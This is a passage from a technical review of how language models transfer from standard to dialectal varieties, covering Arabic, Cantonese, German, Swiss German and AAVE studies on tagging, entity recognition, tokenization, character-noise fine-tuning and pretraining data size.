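The dialects rank in the same order for all eight encoders, with Syrian best and Moroccan worst. The gap for CAMeLBERT-MSA is about 11 points for Syrian, 19 for Egyptian and 24 for Moroccan. CAMeLBERT-MSA also beat the multi-dialect CAMeLBERT by 5 to 10 points on every dialect. This agrees with the probing result that MSA pretraining is good for entities, although the MSA labels favor the MSA model in this comparison.

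Elkhbir and colleagues defined entities broadly, including common nouns such as "the lawyer", "the family" and "port" as well as proper names. Dialects often have their own words for the common nouns, so switching to MSA for names would help less here than in a test with only people, places and organisations. One annotator, a speaker of Moroccan Arabic with a good knowledge of the other two dialects, labelled all the data, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

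The team then added more labelled MSA sentences to the training data. Scores on MSA rose by about 6 to 10 points, depending on the encoder, but the average score across the eight encoders changed by less than half a point on each of the three dialects. The recogniser had apparently learned nearly everything it could about dialect entities from MSA labels after the first 500 sentences, and adding more mainly widened the gap between MSA and dialect scores.

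### Cantonese

Cantonese offers a check on the Arabic pattern in an unrelated language. *CantoNLU* (Min, Ng and colleagues, 2025) assembles seven tasks for written Cantonese and compares four encoders. The first is Google's Chinese BERT, which the paper treats as a Mandarin model with no Cantonese training. Two others are versions of that model that were pretrained further on Cantonese text, a method called continual pretraining. One of them, bert-base-cantonese, already existed and used a private collection of news, social media and web text. The team made the other using 700 million characters of Cantonese, mostly from a public collection of 30 million sentences. They pretrained the fourth model from scratch on the same text.

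The word-sense and acceptability tests use the models without fine-tuning. In the word-sense test, the researchers hide an ambiguous word in several sentences and check whether the model's vectors are more alike for sentences where the word has the same meaning. In the acceptability test, the model has to assign a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a faulty machine translation. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Scores are accuracy or F1, except for parsing, where the score is the percentage of words with the correct link and relation.

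| Task | Mandarin model | bert-base-cantonese | Min and colleagues' adapted model | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word senses | 78.9 | 92.7 | 85.3 | 70.6 |
| Acceptability | 91.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| Cantonese, Mandarin or mixed? | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 73.3 |
| Inference | 93.2 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| Sentiment | 70.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| Parts of speech | 74.6 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
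| Parsing | 25.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 27.9 |

The model trained from scratch is the best on part-of-speech tagging and parsing and the worst on everything else. In Arabic, the standard-variety model kept up on part-of-speech tagging but fell behind on sentiment. In Cantonese, the standard-variety model falls behind on part-of-speech tagging, and all four models score within 1.8 points of one another on sentiment, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 test reviews.

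Min and colleagues recommend models trained from scratch for syntactic tasks, which makes sense given how Cantonese grammar differs from Mandarin. The Mandarin word order is "I give you money", but the Cantonese order is "I give money you". Cantonese also has more particles, and it can double a counting word to mean "every", so *zek3 zek3 gau2* ("every dog") repeats the counting word for dogs before the word for "dog". Patterns learned from Mandarin could mislead a parser in such sentences.

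But differences in grammar probably aren't the main explanation. The team's adapted model was trained on the same 700 million characters of Cantonese as the from-scratch model, yet it scored only 0.2 points higher than the Mandarin model on part-of-speech tagging. Either the earlier Mandarin training interfered, or the from-scratch model's advantage comes from some other difference between the models. Its vocabulary is an obvious candidate. The Chinese BERT splits text into single characters, while the from-scratch model has about 27,000 units of more than one character, so it can often process a Cantonese word as one unit. That should help it label words regardless of grammar.

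The grammar test is also very small. The Cantonese treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical analyses, has about 1,000 sentences and 14,000 words, and the team kept a tenth of it for testing. The from-scratch model's 3.6-point lead over the Mandarin model in tagging parts of speech amounts to about 50 words, and its 2-point lead in parsing to fewer than 30.

The low parsing scores are a bigger problem. The Cantonese parsers were trained on about 900 sentences and scored 28 at best, while the Arabic parsers in the study by Abo Mokh and colleagues were trained on 700 and scored 81 to 85 on their own variety by the same measure. Min and colleagues blame the small treebank and the difficulty of the task, but they also note that parsers for Buryat and Old English have done better with less data. They conclude that current models represent Cantonese poorly. A weakness in how they built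 the parser seems at least as likely. Comparing parsers that get almost three quarters of the words wrong is also not much use for judging which model represents grammar better.

The acceptability test, which also depends on grammar, has 1,600 sentence pairs. The Mandarin model scores highest of the four on it, at 91.7, and the from-scratch model lowest, at 85.7. So the claim that Cantonese reverses the Arabic pattern on syntax holds on two tasks with about 100 test sentences in total, but not on this larger one.

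The lack of any difference on sentiment is more solid, but the reviews may contain little distinctively Cantonese language. Most Cantonese speakers write in Standard Chinese by default, and the team took the reviews from a Hong Kong restaurant site and doesn't describe filtering them by variety. Khalak and colleagues kept only sentences that a classifier assigned to the right country, which probably selected the most dialectal ones. Differences in how the researchers chose the text could therefore explain some of the contrast between Arabic and Cantonese sentiment. Cantonese pretraining makes a large difference on the word-sense test, which consists of Cantonese words with several meanings. The Mandarin model gets 86 of the 109 senses right and bert-base-cantonese gets 101. The from-scratch model gets only 77, probably because 700 million characters are too few to learn word meanings well.

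### Whether a general ranking exists

The tasks don't rank in the same order across these studies. Part-of-speech tagging comes closest to keeping the same rank. In Arabic, it is the task least affected by which variety of the language the pretraining text is in and, once the scales are comparable, by which variety the labelled data is in. Cantonese is the exception, though the evidence for this is thin.

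Results for names vary the most. Name recognition seems to transfer well in the Arabic probes but poorly when the labels come from MSA news. Inoue and colleagues also found that the variety of Arabic used in pretraining mattered most for this task. On entities in MSA news, the MSA model beat the multi-dialect model by 8.3 points, compared with an average of 2.4 for sentiment and 0.5 for parts of speech. This suggests that MSA models may also do well on dialect entities because news and encyclopedia text is full of names, so they have learned more of them and can recognize them whichever variety surrounds them.

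Results from German slightly support the idea that sentence-level tasks are less predictable. In *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025), scores for picking out details such as times and places in requests to a voice assistant differed by at most 5.5 points between Bavarian dialects, while scores for recognising what the user wants were less consistent. Transfer on the same task can also differ between text and speech, as *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) reports for German and Bavarian requests.

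Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, covered 10 tasks and 281 varieties and found that some groups of languages have larger gaps than others across tasks. But they combined existing datasets, so comparing two tasks usually also means comparing different texts, often in different varieties. A fair ranking of abilities would need the same dialect sentences labelled for every task. The MADAR phrasebook comes closest in Arabic, with grammatical analyses for five cities and automatic entity labels for two others, but its tourists' questions about breakfast and hotel rooms contain little sentiment to classify.

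## Spelling, tokenization and speech

In every experiment on tagging, names and sentiment, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, and the model receives only those pieces. When writers have no standard spelling to follow, a dialect word can be cut into pieces that obscure its similarity to its standard counterpart.

### How a tokenizer splits a dialect word

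Most language models use subword tokenization. Before pretraining, developers run an algorithm over a large collection of text to build a vocabulary of pieces, usually tens of thousands. In byte-pair encoding, the most common method, the algorithm starts from single characters, merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds the result to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single pieces, while rare words are built from several. During pretraining the model learns a starting vector for each piece. Developers can't easily change the vocabulary later, because the model would have to relearn those vectors.

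Muñoz-Ortiz, Blaschke and Plank (2024), in *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages*, show how a German BERT splits the phrase for "Welcome!" in standard German and in the Swiss German of Bern. The standard *Herzlich willkommen* becomes three pieces, *Herz*, *lich* and *willkommen*, while the Bernese *Härzlech wiukomme* becomes seven, *Hä*, *rz*, *le*, *ch*, *w*, *iu* and *komme*. *Härzlech* differs from *Herzlich* by two letters, and a German reader would recognise it at once. But the model has no access to the letters, so *Hä* and *Herz* are just two different vocabulary entries, with nothing to mark them as similar.

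Spelling also varies between dialects. "Today" is *heute* in Standard German, *hüt* in a Bern sentence and *höt* in its Lucerne version. The tokenizer can split each form into a different sequence of pieces. The model's later layers combine the pieces with their context, and a model that had seen *Härzlech* often enough could learn what its four pieces mean together. However, the word is too rare for that in most pretraining collections.

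### Algerian Arabic in Latin letters

*Can Multilingual Language Models Transfer to an Unseen Dialect?* (Muller, Sagot and Seddah, 2020) was an early test involving a difference in script as well as spelling. It tested mBERT, Google's multilingual BERT, on Algerian Arabic as people write it on social media, in Latin letters and without fixed rules. mBERT was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages and had seen no text of this kind.

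One of their examples is *Mrhba, Ana 3rbi mn dzaye*, "Hey, I'm Arab from Algeria". The digit 3 stands for an Arabic consonant that has no Latin letter. The first four words also exist in MSA, as *marhaba*, *ana*, *arabi* and *min*, so someone who knows MSA would understand nearly all of the sentence if they heard it. Written this way, it shares no letters with MSA, and therefore no subword pieces.

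The team fine-tuned mBERT on 1,200 labelled sentences in one language at a time and tested it on Algerian. They then repeated the experiment after continuing mBERT's pretraining on 49,546 unlabelled Algerian sentences. The table gives the accuracy of part-of-speech tagging and, for parsing, the percentage of words linked to the correct head, whether or not the relation is labelled correctly.

| Language of the labels | Tagging | Tagging, after further pretraining | Parsing | Parsing, after further pretraining |
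| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maltese | 35.1 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 42.3 |
| French | 33.1 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| English | 30.7 | 44.6 | 32.4 | 38.8 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| Vietnamese | 16.9 | 23.2 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Algerian | 81.6 | 82.6 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Giving every word the most common label would score 20.5 on tagging, and linking every word to its left neighbour would score 18.7 on parsing. Before further pretraining on unlabelled Algerian text, the tagger trained on MSA scored below the tagging baseline and no better than the tagger trained on Vietnamese. The parser trained on MSA did beat its baseline, which suggests that some knowledge of sentence structure transferred between the scripts. The further pretraining raised the MSA tagger's score by 11.5 points and the Vietnamese tagger's by 6.3, and Muller and colleagues conclude that mBERT was making some use of the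 relationship between MSA and Algerian.

French did well for a different reason. Algerian writers often mix Arabic and French within a sentence (code-mixing), and about a third of the words in the labelled Algerian sentences are French. The tagger trained on French got 54% of the labels right on sentences where at least 40% of the words were French. It did poorly on sentences with no French, where the tagger trained on Maltese was the best. Maltese descends from Arabic but has an official spelling in Latin letters. It was not among mBERT's 104 languages either, so its tagger probably benefited from the structure Maltese shares with Algerian. Further pretraining improved the French tagger by about 15 points on the sentences without French, leaving it within 2.4 points of the Maltese tagger.

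The paper counts all this as successful transfer because it beat the baselines. But a tagger that is right 47% of the time is of little use, and training the same model on 1,172 labelled Algerian sentences raised its accuracy to 82%. The script result makes it more likely that Latin spelling contributed to the Algerian exception in Khalak and colleagues' tagging results.

### Text, speech and transcription in German dialects

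German dialects use the same alphabet as Standard German, so most of the difficulty in reading them comes from spelling, which recordings don't have. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* compares three kinds of system trained only on Standard German. A text-only system classifies written sentences, a speech-only system classifies recordings directly, and the third kind transcribes recordings and passes the transcripts to the text classifier.

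The main task is to identify which of ten things a voice assistant user wants, such as setting an alarm or booking a restaurant. The training data contain about 2,500 German requests, each available as text and as a recording. The test data contain 412 requests, each in German and Bavarian, from xSID, a multilingual collection of such requests. One native speaker of both varieties recorded all the test sentences under the same conditions, so differences between voices or microphones can't explain the results.

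The table shows accuracy for six of the systems. XLM-R large is the bigger version of the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, and Whisper is a family of speech recognisers from OpenAI.

| System | German | Bavarian | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: XLM-R large | 85.9 | 59.0 | 26.9 |
| Text: mBERT | 83.5 | 65.0 | 18.5 |
| Speech: Whisper large-v3 | 82.7 | 72.5 | 10.2 |
| Speech: Whisper small | 80.3 | 69.2 | 11.1 |
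| Whisper large-v3 transcript, then XLM-R large | 85.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 |
| Whisper tiny transcript, then XLM-R large | 73.9 | 45.6 | 28.3 |

A text model performs best on German, and a speech model performs best on Bavarian. Performance drops less from German to Bavarian for mBERT than for XLM-R large, probably because mBERT is the only one of the four text models with Bavarian in its pretraining data.

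The comparison between XLM-R large and Whisper large-v3 somewhat favors speech, since the Whisper encoder has about twice as many parameters. Whisper medium, which is about the size of XLM-R large, scores 62.6 on Bavarian, only 3.6 points above XLM-R large, whose score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across three training runs. But speech also leads among the smaller models, where Whisper small scores 69.2 and text models of the same size score 54.4 to 65.0. A small drop from German to Bavarian does not always mean a good Bavarian score. The speech model mHuBERT, which was never trained to transcribe, dropped only 6.1 points, from 59.7 to 53.6, but did worse on Bavarian than XLM-R large.

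The team suggests that speech models are more robust because audio is continuous. A slightly different vowel gives a slightly different signal, whereas in text it can give a completely different set of tokens. This fits earlier research, which found that multilingual speech models represent similar sounds similarly, but the study did not test the explanation directly.

The transcribing systems gave the most mixed results, which depended on what the recogniser wrote down. Some recognisers turn each stretch of sound into letters without using information about which words are likely. Whisper also contains a component that works like a language model, and it tends to write fluent Standard German whatever the speaker's dialect. This rewriting of dialect in standard form, called normalization, gives the text classifier the kind of text it was trained on.

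Transcribing speech before classifying it can work well for Swiss German. The test, which sorts sentences into ten topics, has no German recordings for training, so only the text-only and transcribing systems could be compared. XLM-R large scored 58.3 on written German and 48.7 on written Swiss German. On Whisper large-v3's transcripts of spoken Swiss German it scored 56.8, recovering 8.1 of the 9.6 points lost on written Swiss German. The same classifier scored 35.2 on transcripts from a recogniser without a language model.

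Whisper large-v3 in effect translated Swiss German speech into Standard German. Its transcripts had a word error rate of 24% against the Standard German version of the sentences and 75% against the Swiss German version. The word error rate is the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a transcript into a reference text, as a percentage of the words in the reference.

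Bavarian normalization mostly failed, with error rates of 67% against the German version and 68% against the Bavarian one. Part of the 67% reflects differences in wording, because translators had produced the German and Bavarian requests separately from English. A member of the team checked 125 of the transcripts by hand and found that Whisper large-v3 had preserved the meaning of 20% of the Bavarian requests, compared with 84% of the German ones. A keyword that revealed the request survived in 57% of the Bavarian requests, which is why the classifier still did fairly well. For example, *Zoag ma olle Erinnerungen*, "show me all reminders", became *Zeug mir alle Erinnerungen*, "beget me all reminders", which kept the word for "reminders". *Zoag alle Wegga*, "show all alarms", became *Zwerg-Olewecke*, which begins with the German word for "dwarf" and is otherwise nonsense.

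The study does not explain why normalization worked for one dialect group and not the other. Swiss television often puts Standard German subtitles on Swiss German speech, and Whisper may have learned from such material, although its documentation doesn't list Swiss German. The Swiss sentences also seem to be longer and closer to news text than requests to a voice assistant, which gives a language model more context.

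For Bavarian, classifying recordings directly scored 5.6 to 17.9 points higher than first transcribing them with the same speech model. For Standard German, the two approaches were nearly equal except with the smallest Whisper model, so a developer who tested only on Standard German would have no reason to prefer either. The Bavarian result rests on one person reading prepared sentences aloud. Spontaneous requests from many speakers would probably be harder for every system, but nobody knows whether all systems would get worse by the same amount.

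### English dialects and character-level input

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that removing bad word splits did not close the gap for varieties of English, which suggests that bad splitting is not the main problem.

Yang's main test set, adapted from the ReDial benchmark, has 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning. Each problem exists in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Eight current models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, all did worse on the AAVE versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 points.

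The tokenizer matters much less for English dialects than for Bernese. In a collection of AAVE tweets with standard rewrites, the AAVE versions were split into only 0.07 more pieces per word on average. A second collection imitates five varieties by applying grammatical rules to standard text. Its Appalachian, Chicano and AAVE versions were split into more pieces than the standard text, and its Indian and Singaporean versions into fewer.

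Yang then gave nine smaller models the problems split into single characters. The accuracy gap between the standard and AAVE versions widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant change overall. A probe could still identify the variety of a problem from a model's internal vectors, with at least 99% accuracy under normal tokenization and at least 86% with characters.

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Averaged over nine models, the loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on AAVE text than on the standard version of the same problem. Since e to the power of 0.56 is 1.75, a model typically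 gives the correct next token 1.75 times as much probability in the standard text, for example 0.35 against 0.20.

This shows that AAVE is less predictable to the models, as expected of any variety that is rare in the training data, but not that they understand it less well. A model with perfect knowledge of both varieties would still give lower probabilities to the rarer one, at least until it had read enough of the text to identify the variety. Mathematics and programming problems in AAVE are probably even rarer than AAVE conversation.

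The second measurement is the gradient, a list of numbers calculated from a text. Each number is how much the loss would change with a small adjustment to one of the model's parameters. Training shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so texts with similar gradients change the model in similar ways. Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

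The standard and AAVE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated standard problems. When Yang randomly deleted 15% of the characters in a standard problem, its similarity to the original was 0.36. Yang concludes that a text's form affects what a model learns from it more than its meaning does.

That is probably true, but the 0.57 needs careful interpretation. The unrelated problems in Yang's baseline came from the same benchmark and are all in the standard language, so they share a dialect as well as a format, a register and many stock phrases. Comparing each AAVE problem with unrelated standard problems as well would show whether shared meaning adds any similarity when the dialects differ. Without that comparison, the result is better evidence of how strongly a text's form affects gradients than of whether the models connect the two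 versions.

The errors also don't seem to come from spelling. On the reasoning problems, AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Later training doesn't seem to correct the difference either. Yang tested ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while developers train it to be helpful. Each model scored the same answer to the standard and AAVE versions of a problem. Most had a statistically significant preference on average, but it was small and depended on the subject. They favoured the standard version for programming and the AAVE version for logic and planning.

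### Can a tokenizer swap settle the question?

Yang's character experiment tests whether a model fails on dialect because the tokenizer splits the prompt badly at inference. The results suggest that this is not the full explanation, but they don't show how tokenization affected the model during pretraining.

Suppose a model learned the word "building" as one piece and met "buildin'" only a few hundred times, as a string of fragments. Much of what it learned about "building" would never have become attached to "buildin'". Feeding it "buildin'" letter by letter afterwards can't restore that connection, because the parameters haven't changed since pretraining. The gap would therefore survive the swap even if the tokenizer had caused all of it. In both varieties, the swap also gives the model input in a form it rarely saw in training, which could hide a real improvement on the dialect. Yang relies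 here on earlier work showing that models keep most of their behaviour when the tokenization changes, and says that the study can't identify the point at which the gap arises because it trained no models.

A direct test would pretrain two models on the same text, one with subword pieces and one without. The German study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues comes close. They pretrained a pixel model, which turns each sentence into an image, cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and learns to fill in hidden squares. As images, *Härzlech* and *Herzlich* look nearly the same. They compared this model with two German BERT models pretrained on the same text, one that distinguishes capital letters and one that doesn't.

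After fine-tuning on Standard German requests from xSID, the pixel model recognised what the user wanted in 83.8% of the Swiss German requests, against 62.4% and 57.6% for the two BERT models. In South Tyrolean, a Bavarian dialect spoken in Italy, it scored 88.6%, against 79.8% and 76.2%. In the dialect of Upper Bavaria it led the better BERT model by only 0.6 points, and on Standard German it was slightly worse than both. It was also better at tagging most of the dialects, but the margin depended on the training data. With one set of labelled German sentences, it led by 14 points on Alsatian and 8 on Swiss German. With another, it led by 4 points on Alsatian and less than half a point on Swiss German.

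On topic classification, however, the BERT models did better in most comparisons. This may be because the task was hard for every model, with accuracy of only about 50% on Standard German. Pixel models also learn by reconstructing images, so their input is not the only difference from BERT. Still, this comparison is better evidence about training than a swap at inference, and it suggests that tokenization considerably reduces performance on German dialects.

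The English and German findings are compatible because Bernese differs from Standard German largely in spelling that follows pronunciation, while the AAVE problems differ from Standard English mainly in grammar and word choice and need few extra tokens. Changing the tokenizer can remove only the spelling differences.

### Character noise in training

Misspelling words in the training examples is a cheaper remedy than pretraining a new model. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, give the example of "sunny", which is *sonnig* in German and *sunnig* in Swiss German. The one-letter difference changes the tokens from *sonn* and *ig* to *sun* and *nig*. If the model fails to connect *sunnig* with the weather, it may misinterpret the whole request.

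Their method randomly adds, deletes or replaces one letter in a word, or swaps two neighbouring letters, so that "straw" might become "sjtraw", "staw", "strow" or "strwa". They fine-tuned on the original sentences and noisy copies, without any dialect text. The table shows accuracy on requests to a voice assistant, without noise and with the best noise setting for each variety.

| Model | Tested on | No noise | Best with noise |
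| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German BERT | Standard German | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| German BERT | Swiss German | 74.9 | 95.3 |
| German BERT | South Tyrolean | 59.5 | 91.7 |
| Italian BERT | Standard Italian | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Italian BERT | Neapolitan | 79.9 | 93.4 |

These are very large gains for almost no extra work, and the noise did not harm the standard variety. Picking the best of eight noise settings after the test slightly exaggerates the gains, but nearly all the settings helped. The Swiss German score is also well above the pixel model's 83.8, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because the same German BERT without noise scored 74.9 on Swiss German here and 57.6 in the pixel study.

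Noise did not help with the other two tasks, sorting Moldovan news by topic with a Romanian model and judging the sentiment of Latin American tweets with a model fine-tuned on tweets from Spain. Srivastava and Chiang attribute this partly to the tasks. A request usually contains a word that reveals the answer, and the model only has to recognise that word despite its spelling, whereas topic and sentiment depend more on the whole text. But the varieties also differ. Moldovan news and Peruvian tweets mostly follow the standard spelling, so training with noise had little to prepare the model for. The study could not separate the two explanations because it had no data that combined every task with every kind of variety. Noise also cannot help when the dialect uses a different word, as when the German requests have *Alarm* and the Swiss German ones have *Wecker*.

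In *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023) trained part-of-speech taggers on eight sets of standard-language text, with noise in 0% to 95% of the words, and tested them on dialects and regional languages. The table shows accuracy for models pretrained on only one language. Bokmål is one of the two written standards of Norwegian.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0% | 15% | 35% | 95% |
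| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | Alsatian | 44 | 71 | 76 | 77 |
| German | Swiss German | 55 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| German | German | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Bokmål | West Norwegian | 33 | 59 | 66 | 59 |
| Finnish | Ostrobothnian Finnish | 81 | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| MSA | Egyptian | 67 | 70 | 66 | 50 |
| MSA | Maghrebi | 51 | 54 | 53 | 42 |
| MSA | MSA | 94 | 93 | 89 | 67 |

Adding noise nearly doubled accuracy on Alsatian but raised it by only three points in Egyptian and Maghrebi Arabic, and a large amount of noise ruined the Arabic taggers. Noise also slightly lowered accuracy on Finnish. The effect also depended on the model. With XLM-R in place of the Norwegian model, 15% noise lowered accuracy on West Norwegian from 67 to 62.

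The weak effect in Arabic probably reflects how the dialects differ from MSA. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so many differences in pronunciation don't appear in writing, while German spelling includes every vowel. The remaining differences in Arabic are more often in the words themselves and in their prefixes and endings, and random misspelling doesn't help with those. The Arabic model also separates stems from affixes before it tokenizes, and with that step it splits dialect words no more often than MSA words. In most of the other languages, dialect words are split more often than standard ones.

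Blaschke and colleagues think this difference in splitting is the key to the method. They compared the share of words that the tokenizer splits in the training data and in the dialect data, and found that accuracy was usually highest when the two shares were closest. The gap between the shares predicted accuracy better than the number of word pieces the two datasets had in common. Noise also breaks up the standard words, so the model is trained to combine fragments.

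The correlation is weaker evidence for that account than it looks. It is calculated across noise levels for the same pair of varieties, and noise changes both the share of split words and the quality of the training text. The correlation is just as strong, at −0.96, when the same model is trained and tested on MSA, where no dialect is involved and noise simply does damage. It is still a useful practical guide, because comparing the two shares takes much less computation than training a tagger at every noise level.

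Another remedy leaves the spelling unchanged and randomly drops entries from the tokenizer's vocabulary during fine-tuning, so that the model is trained on several segmentations of the same word. Blaschke and colleagues cite earlier work in which this had an effect somewhat similar to noise. *BERTwich* (2023) adds new layers to a pretrained BERT, then continues its pretraining on artificially misspelled text. This improved results on dialectal and noisy text, and the new upper layers represented dialect sentences better than BERT's own layers did.

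The simplest approach would be to give the model more dialect text so it learns the spellings. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, tested whether that works by altering English Wikipedia sentences in nine controlled ways. One alteration replaces consonants with similar ones, so that "boots" becomes "poodz", which the tokenizer splits into *p*, *ood* and *z*. Another replaces words with more specific ones, such as "boot" with "buskin". They fine-tuned BERT on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 altered sentences and measured how well it filled in missing words.

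When spelling was altered, BERT improved with a few examples and then levelled off, so more data did not solve the problem. When words and meanings were new, it needed far more data but then improved greatly. The alterations are artificial and BERT is small by current standards, so the exact amounts of data don't transfer to today's models. But real dialects differ from their standards in both spelling and vocabulary, and extra pretraining text should help most with the vocabulary.

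## Pretraining data: how much, and from which varieties

Among the Arabic encoders that Khalak and colleagues compared, the largest pretraining collection is about 9,000 times the size of the smallest. The table gives the sizes in tokens, which for most of these models means words.

| Model | Varieties | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | MSA, dialects, Classical Arabic | 17.3 billion |
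| CAMeLBERT-MSA | MSA | 12.6 billion |
| CAMeLBERT-DA | many dialects | 5.8 billion |
| SaudiBERT | Saudi | 2.7 billion |
| EgyBERT | Egyptian | 1.07 billion |
| DarijaBERT | Moroccan | 100 million |
| AraRoBERTa | Saudi | 45.4 million |
| AraRoBERTa | Egyptian | 37.2 million |
| DziriBERT | Algerian | 20 million |
| AraRoBERTa | Omani | 3.8 million |
| AraRoBERTa | Lebanese | 3.6 million |
| AraRoBERTa | Jordanian | 2.6 million |
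| AraRoBERTa | Algerian | 1.9 million |

Khalak and colleagues conclude that dialect-specific models consistently beat the general ones only when they were pretrained on a lot of dialect text. Their main examples are two pairs of models. EgyBERT, which often beats the general models on Egyptian, was pretrained on 29 times as much text as AraRoBERTa's Egyptian model. DziriBERT was pretrained on about 10 times as much as AraRoBERTa's Algerian model.

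They also plotted the amount of pretraining text against score and found that models with more text scored higher. But the tests were in MSA, so the plot shows how well dialect models handle the standard, not how much text a model needs for its own dialect. Some of the trend may come from MSA in the dialect collections. SaudiBERT, EgyBERT and DziriBERT were trained on text selected by location, which lets in some MSA, and larger collections of this kind contain more of it.

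### DziriBERT and its 20 million tokens

DziriBERT doesn't fit the claim well, because it often beats the general models on Algerian despite being trained on less than half as much text as AraRoBERTa's Saudi model. So no single number of tokens counts as "a lot" for every dialect. One possible explanation is that little of what a general model has learned applies to a dialect far from MSA, so a small dialect-specific model can beat it more easily.

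Abdaoui, Oussalah and colleagues (2021) provide a way to check this in *DziriBERT*. They collected 1.1 million Algerian tweets, about 150 MB of text, and trained the model on them for 50 passes, which took ten days on one GPU. They then fine-tuned it and several general models on two Algerian collections, one of tweets, mostly in Arabic letters, and one of sentences entirely in Latin letters. MARBERT, one of the general models, was trained on 128 GB of text, including a billion tweets. The table shows accuracy.

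| Model | Tweets, sentiment | Tweets, emotion | Latin letters, sentiment | Latin letters, topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DziriBERT | 80.5 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| MARBERT | 80.6 | 70.2 | 58.0 | 49.0 |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | 77.7 | 69.1 | 49.4 | 47.0 |
| CAMeLBERT-DA | 75.2 | 66.0 | 40.9 | 43.7 |

DziriBERT and MARBERT tie on the tweets. DziriBERT clearly wins only on Latin-letter text, where the script explains much of its lead. CAMeLBERT's pretraining data excluded every line without Arabic characters, so it contained almost no Algerian in Latin letters. Genre probably matters too, since MARBERT, the general model that matches DziriBERT on tweets, was pretrained on a billion of them.

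The tie may slightly understate DziriBERT's performance on Algerian Arabic. Abdaoui and colleagues found that the tweet collection also includes posts in MSA and other dialects, and that DziriBERT made more mistakes than MARBERT on these posts.

Moroccan Arabic is another test of the distance explanation, because it is also a Maghrebi dialect and DarijaBERT was trained on five times as much text as DziriBERT. If distance lowered the amount of text needed, DarijaBERT should beat the general models at least as often as DziriBERT does. But Khalak and colleagues single out EgyBERT and DziriBERT, not DarijaBERT, as the models that often beat the general ones. This is weak evidence, but together with the results on Latin letters it suggests that script and genre explain more of DziriBERT's success than distance does.

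A model probably also needs a minimum amount of pretraining data. Inoue and colleagues cite earlier work on English in which a model needed 10 to 100 million words to encode most grammatical and semantic features reliably, and far more to do well on typical tasks. DziriBERT's training data is within the 10 to 100 million word range, while the data for AraRoBERTa's Omani, Lebanese, Jordanian and Algerian models is below it.

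### More text or closer text

Inoue and colleagues tested size and variety separately when they built the CAMeLBERT models. They cut the MSA collection in stages from 12.6 billion words to 636 million and pretrained a new model at each size. The table compares the largest and smallest of these models with the CAMeLBERT models for other varieties. All of them have the same vocabulary and trained for the same number of steps. The last column gives the average score on five dialect tests: part-of-speech tagging in Egyptian and Gulf Arabic, and three dialect identification tests.

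| Pretraining text | Words | Entities in MSA news | Tagging, Egyptian | Five dialect tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | 12.6 billion | 82.4 | 93.6 | 74.2 |
| MSA, reduced | 636 million | 80.8 | 93.6 | 73.9 |
| Dialects | 5.8 billion | 74.1 | 92.7 | 72.9 |
| Classical Arabic | 847 million | 67.9 | 92.3 | 72.1 |
| All three | 17.3 billion | 80.8 | 93.6 | 74.4 |

Inoue and colleagues found that removing 95% of the Modern Standard Arabic pretraining text lowered scores by 1.6 points on named-entity recognition and hardly at all on the dialect tests. Switching to text in another variety lowered named-entity scores by 8 to 15 points. They concluded that the pretraining text's closeness to the task's variety matters more than its size.

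That conclusion holds for the MSA tests but not for the dialect ones, where the reduced MSA model, trained on 636 million words, did better than the multi-dialect model, trained on 5.8 billion. Most of the difference comes from one test, identifying which country a tweet comes from, in which an estimated 38% of the text was MSA. Without that test, the two models are within 0.3 points of each other. Either way, nine times as much dialect text brought no advantage, perhaps because a mix of many dialects isn't especially close to any one of them.

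The experiment provides little evidence about dialects with small collections, because its smallest collection had 636 million words and most of the dialect-specific models were trained on far less. Every model also trained for a million steps, so training on the reduced collection repeated the same text many more times. The result shows that a model can do without most of the MSA text if it still trains for the same number of steps.

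### How varieties interfere with each other

Negative interference is a drop in a model's performance on one variety caused by training it on others. It happens because the varieties share parameters, and each training step adjusts those parameters to fit the text in that step.

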